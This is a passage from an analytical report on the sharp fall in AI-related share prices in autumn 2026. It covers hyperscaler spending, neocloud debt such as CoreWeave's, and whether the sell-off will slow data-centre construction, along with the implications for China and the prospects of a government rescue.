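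However, China's recent progress in AI makes such a war less attractive. Chinese models are generally thought to be only months behind American ones. While the gap stays that small, Chinese leaders have little reason to invade just to slow American AI, since a failed invasion could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

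## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

A crash in AI shares may already have begun. The main index of chip shares fell by more than 43% between June and late November 2026, and some companies that build data centres can now borrow only at very high interest rates. Yet by early December the largest buyers of AI chips had hardly changed their plans, and Nvidia still expected its sales to grow quickly. The fall is too recent to have had much effect on AI progress.

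### From the October record to December

The Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October. A week later, traders were selling off the bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest cloud companies specialising in AI. ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026) reports that Dell's shares fell 11% in a day after analysts at Barclays wrote that businesses were spending only about 5% of their computing budgets on AI.

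On 29 October Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its value, or about $500 billion. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI* that it was the worst trading day in the company's history. Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled, but Alphabet's total revenue and earnings were below analysts' forecasts. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Nvidia lost almost $450 billion in value that day, and a fund that tracks chip shares had its worst day since March 2020, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026).

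Prices then swung sharply. The chip index fell 10.7% on 20 November, and Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the next trading day, as NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang Rally Hits A Wall* reported. By 25 November they were falling again. The Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, was briefly 20% below its October high, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). A fall of 20% is the usual definition of a bear market.

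The recovery since then has been uneven. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,187 on 4 December, about an eighth below its record. Nvidia closed at $138.81, 43% below its high for the year, according to International Business Times' *Will Nvidia Stock Keep Falling or Rebound Soon?* Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, at $83 each. They fell below $74 within a week, then rose to about $120 by 3 December.

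### Why investors sold

The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) reported that Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG thought higher interest rates were the real problem. Rates had risen partly because the war in Iran pushed up inflation, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise them again on 9 December. Higher rates make loans more expensive and also make distant profits worth less today. An investor who can earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay about $68 now for $100 of profit in ten years, but only about $61 if they can earn 5%. That is a fall of only 9%, so rates alone can't easily explain why chip shares fell by more than 40%.

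Investors also doubted that AI would earn back its cost. Shares in the server maker HPE fell 16% even though the company had raised its revenue forecast, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Dell's shares fell too, although it had raised its forecasts for the third time that year. Investors seem to have worried more about how long customers could keep buying than about current sales.

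OpenAI's revenue gave investors a reason to worry. In September, media reports put its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at about $70 billion, but the company's own figure was close to $50 billion. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure had included gross revenue from partnerships. At the end of November, annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal target. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) attributed much of the shortfall to the weak debut of the company's GPT-6.2 model.

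OpenAI's stalled growth is bad news for its suppliers but weak evidence that demand for AI has stalled, because customers may have chosen its rivals. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). However, those figures only run through September, just before OpenAI's growth stalled.

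Politics was another cause. The Democrats' victory in the midterms made investors expect tougher regulation and more obstacles to building data centres. On 25 November President Trump also proposed new tariffs on imports from 14 trading partners, which could raise the cost of equipment.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. American officials accuse her of having ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November after Trump urged it to, which explains that day's jump in the share price. According to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% on Report of Delayed SEC Filing*, he told the Senate in December that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information but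 believed people were smuggling Nvidia's chips into China.

The next day Nvidia delayed its quarterly report, citing the board's investigation into Huang and possible violations of export controls, according to The Standard's *Nvidia delays quarterly filing as board probes CEO Huang, export-control practices*. The scandal worsened the sell-off but can't have started it, because AI shares had already been falling for five weeks when Huang resigned.

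### Spending, cash and revenue

Four hyperscalers plan to spend $720–740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The table combines figures from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, with Microsoft's quarterly spending as Chittum reported it:

| Company | Spent July–September | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
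| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

This spending has cut the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after paying for new equipment and buildings, from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. All four still report large profits because depreciation spreads the cost of a chip over several years. Bank of America expects hyperscalers to invest as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027 and to spend about $163 billion more cash than they bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

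The research firm Gartner estimates that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to cover the capital spending they have announced, the cost of financing it and a 12% return. It expects businesses and consumers to spend at most $3.6 trillion on AI services from those data centres. It also expects companies that own much of the infrastructure to receive less than half of all AI revenue. On this forecast, owners' revenue would not reach the level they need until 2032 at the earliest, and they would write off trillions of dollars.

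Missing Gartner's target would make the data centres a poor investment but would not be a reason to switch them off. Gartner's revenue forecast could also be too low. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly 13 times as much as a year earlier. But even if the forecast were off by 50%, a gap of about $3 trillion would remain.

### Which companies are most exposed

Bond prices give a rough ranking of how risky investors thought each company was. On 1 December, a buyer of bonds due in 2031 could expect to earn about 5.5% a year from Amazon and 16.2% from CoreWeave, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres, was in between, at 8.7% on bonds due in 2035.

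Hyperscalers are the safest because they have large profits from advertising, shopping and software. If lenders became nervous, hyperscalers could cut construction to what their operations can fund. But they also spend the most, so even a modest cut would affect AI progress more than the failure of several neoclouds.

AI developers have less to fall back on. Anthropic has committed to about $901 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. But only $70.7 billion was due within a year of September, and Anthropic expected its November share sales to bring in about $104.8 billion after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). That would cover the year's commitments even without any income from customers.

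OpenAI is more exposed. It has committed to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, equal to 15 years of revenue at the current rate, and it loses far more money than Anthropic. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it is unlikely to run out of money soon. But if its revenue stays flat, it will have to persuade investors to pay for most of the rest of its commitments.

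Neoclouds are in the worst position. In the third quarter, CoreWeave had an operating profit of $207 million and paid $846 million in interest (CoreWeave, 2026). In the first nine months, it spent $23.6 billion on equipment and buildings, over four times the $5.6 billion of cash its operations produced (Protos, *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early*, 2026).

CoreWeave's 2031 bonds pay 9.75% interest a year. In late November they sold so far below face value that their yield reached almost 18%. CoreWeave's payments on these bonds have not changed, but new lenders would want a similar return. Borrowing another $10 billion at 18% would cost it $1.8 billion a year in interest, instead of $975 million at the original rate.

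The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied about a 60% chance of default within five years, while bettors on the website Polymarket gave the company a 28% chance of bankruptcy by 2029. The insurance price probably overstates the risk, because sellers charge extra for taking it on.

CoreWeave can still borrow cheaply if a safer company backs the loan. In early December it raised about $4.35 billion at roughly three percentage points above the benchmark rate, *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* reported. The loan was secured on chips that serve a contract with Meta. Nvidia has also promised to buy, until April 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* If demand for computing fell, Nvidia would have to pay for this unwanted capacity while its own sales were falling.

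### How a share-price fall can cancel a data centre

A fall in share prices does not take any money out of a company's bank account. It reaches construction through new funding, as this invented example shows:

1. A neocloud plans a $10 billion data centre. It wants to borrow $8 billion and raise $2 billion by selling shares. A tenant has agreed to pay rent that would leave $1.1 billion a year after running costs.
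2. AI shares fall. The neocloud must now sell twice as many shares to raise its $2 billion, and its existing shareholders object.
3. Lenders also worry that the neocloud will fail, so they ask for 15% interest instead of 9%. The annual interest bill rises from $720 million to $1.2 billion, more than the rent can cover.
4. The neocloud delays construction while it looks for cheaper money. If it misses the delivery date, the tenant may have the right to leave.
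5. Without a tenant, the project has no income to show lenders. The neocloud cancels it, along with its order for chips.

Parts of this chain are already visible. KSL's *Private credit roundup* reports that lenders prefer projects that are nearly finished and charge more for the rest. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026) reports that several companies, including the data-centre developer SB Energy, have delayed or shelved plans to sell shares to the public, and that some leases let customers cancel if a data centre is late.

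Cancellations could then spread, because AI companies invest in one another. Nvidia has guaranteed part of the value of an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. If OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia could lose a customer just as it had to honour the guarantee, leaving it with less money to support others. Equipment makers made the same mistake in the 1990s when they lent to telecom companies.

A hyperscaler that pays for a data centre itself can keep building when its share price falls. Alphabet, for example, lost $500 billion of market value in one day without lowering its spending plan.

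### Have companies cut back?

The four hyperscalers' combined planned spending for 2026 fell only slightly in October, from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Google had signed purchase commitments of $924 billion by the end of September, which would make a sudden stop difficult. But these companies set out their plans in late October, before the worst of the sell-off, so the plans don't reflect how managers reacted to it.

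On 10 November, CoreWeave kept its plan to spend $37–39 billion in 2026 but ruled out more unsecured borrowing at current rates by its parent company through 2027, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). It hopes to fund most of its 2027 spending with advance payments from customers and help from partners such as Nvidia. CoreWeave also said that rents for its older chips had risen 30–50% in a quarter. The company has an incentive to sound optimistic, but if the rents are accurate, they are strong evidence that AI computing was still scarce.

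Many data-centre projects have been delayed or cancelled this year, mostly for reasons other than share prices. Analysts at Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the American AI data centres due in 2026 to be late or cancelled, mainly because developers could not get enough power or electrical equipment (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). Local opposition stopped at least $260 billion of projects in the first nine months of the year, about half of it between July and September (Random Lengths News, 2026, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*). All of this came before the October record. Some of the lost projects may never have been realistic, since analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of planned American capacity credible.

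Opposition to data centres could still do more damage than the sell-off. UBS estimated that construction pauses put about 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028 at risk. Goldman Sachs thought temporary bans could affect 45% of all planned capacity, much of it in Texas, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. A state can refuse permission however much money a company has, and a recovery in share prices would not change residents' minds. In an August poll, 75% of Americans opposed building a data centre near their home.

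Developers could respond by building in other states or abroad, though this would take some extra time and money. Construction bans might help companies that already own data centres, because they would face fewer new competitors. CoreWeave says that almost all of its power is already connected or has permits.

AI companies are still raising money, though some are finding it harder. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, at a price above the range it had first proposed. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares, including $12.5 billion from Google and AMD, much of which they had already promised. OpenAI, however, postponed its listing, reduced the size of its latest private funding round and accepted a lower valuation than it had wanted. Companies also sold $67 billion of AI-related bonds in just over a week from 29 October. Bank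 of America expects such borrowing to rise by 31% in 2027 and then fall by 23% in 2028.

Chip orders show no sign of a contraction. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier, and it forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter (The National, *Nvidia posts strong outlook as board says it will not reinstate Jensen*, 2026). It expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, which covers most of 2027, and says this forecast accounts for customers' access to capital (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA Stock Gains After-Hours*). Nvidia repeated the forecast in early December. Some caution is warranted because its report was late and investors do not yet know whether it will have to correct earlier figures.

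Layoffs would be a poor early sign, because a company can cut jobs while buying more servers, as Meta did in 2022. So far, no clear evidence shows that leading developers have dismissed researchers because of the sell-off. Anthropic plans to use part of its new funding to hire and keep staff.

### A correction or the start of a contraction?

On the optimistic reading, share prices had risen too far and are returning to a sensible level, while the research continues. Leicht expected this before the sell-off, arguing in *Bubble Politics* that a crash would lower the leading developers' valuations and make it harder for them to get compute and talent, but that companies had already committed most of the money for the next few years of building. Many researchers also care about the work itself and would stay for less pay. Nvidia's orders, Anthropic's revenue and chip rents all fit this view.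 NDTV Profit observed of the fall on 4 December that slower growth at one large customer does not necessarily mean fewer chip orders across the industry.

The pessimistic reading is that the cuts have not had time to appear, since railway and telecom construction also continued for a while after share prices peaked. We would therefore expect the strong orders of December 2026 whether or not cuts are coming. Leicht also wrote before hyperscalers' free cash flow had fallen so far, and a commitment is reliable only if the company can pay. OpenAI has promised to buy far more compute than it can currently afford.

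The optimistic reading seems more likely to be right about 2027, because the richest companies plan to spend more and developers have raised a lot of cash. The outlook for 2028 is much less certain. By then, OpenAI will have needed more outside money, construction bans may have reduced the number of sites, and hyperscalers will know whether customers are paying enough to justify spending another trillion dollars. Neoclouds may lose their independence before then. Gartner expects over 80% of them to do so by 2030, although buyers would probably keep their data centres running.

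### Would a crash help China?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could gain in the long run from a crash. American companies short of money might raise their prices and concentrate on rich customers and military contracts. Chinese developers, with more state support and cheaper models that anyone can download, could then win customers in developing countries. Once a country had built Chinese AI into its infrastructure, switching would be expensive.

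This is a plausible account of who would supply the world's AI, but a much weaker guide to who would have the best systems. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips because of export controls, and a fall in American share prices would not remove those controls. Chinese developers would catch up mainly if American developers slowed down. Chatham House also expected a crash to come partly because language models were reaching a plateau. Progress has since sped up, so American companies would enter a slump with better products than Chatham House assumed.

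Price competition is a more immediate danger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that some investors already doubt whether Anthropic can keep growing quickly while other companies offer cheaper, openly available tools. A recession would give customers another reason to choose cheaper models. That would reduce the income American developers use to buy compute, even if their models remained better.

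Military contracts would replace little of the lost income, since the Pentagon's 2025 awards to four American developers totaled less than CoreWeave paid in interest in one quarter.

### Would the government step in?

The American government has not announced a plan to rescue AI companies, but it has shown it is willing to intervene. Trump persuaded Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive within days. Helping a company pay its debts would be a much larger step and would probably need support from Congress, where Democrats have just gained seats.

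Officials could help in less expensive ways, such as speeding up federal permits, guaranteeing loans or promising to buy computing for public use. Leicht points out that AI companies already depend on political support for large contracts and favourable treatment on energy and copyright. He worries that a crash would weaken this support, because politicians would conclude that AI had been overhyped. But competition with China could persuade them that American developers were too important to lose.

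The case for a rescue would depend on who was losing money. If a neocloud failed, its creditors could sell its data centres to a richer company, and the public would hardly notice. The government would find it harder to ignore a threat to banks, insurers or pension funds. The investment firm Carlyle estimates that private credit funds, which lend money from large investors outside the banking system, may have to supply about $1 trillion for AI computing. That is more than half the assets they now manage, so heavy losses on AI could reduce their lending to companies outside AI. The government might then spend money to protect the lenders, but that money might not pay for any new data centres.
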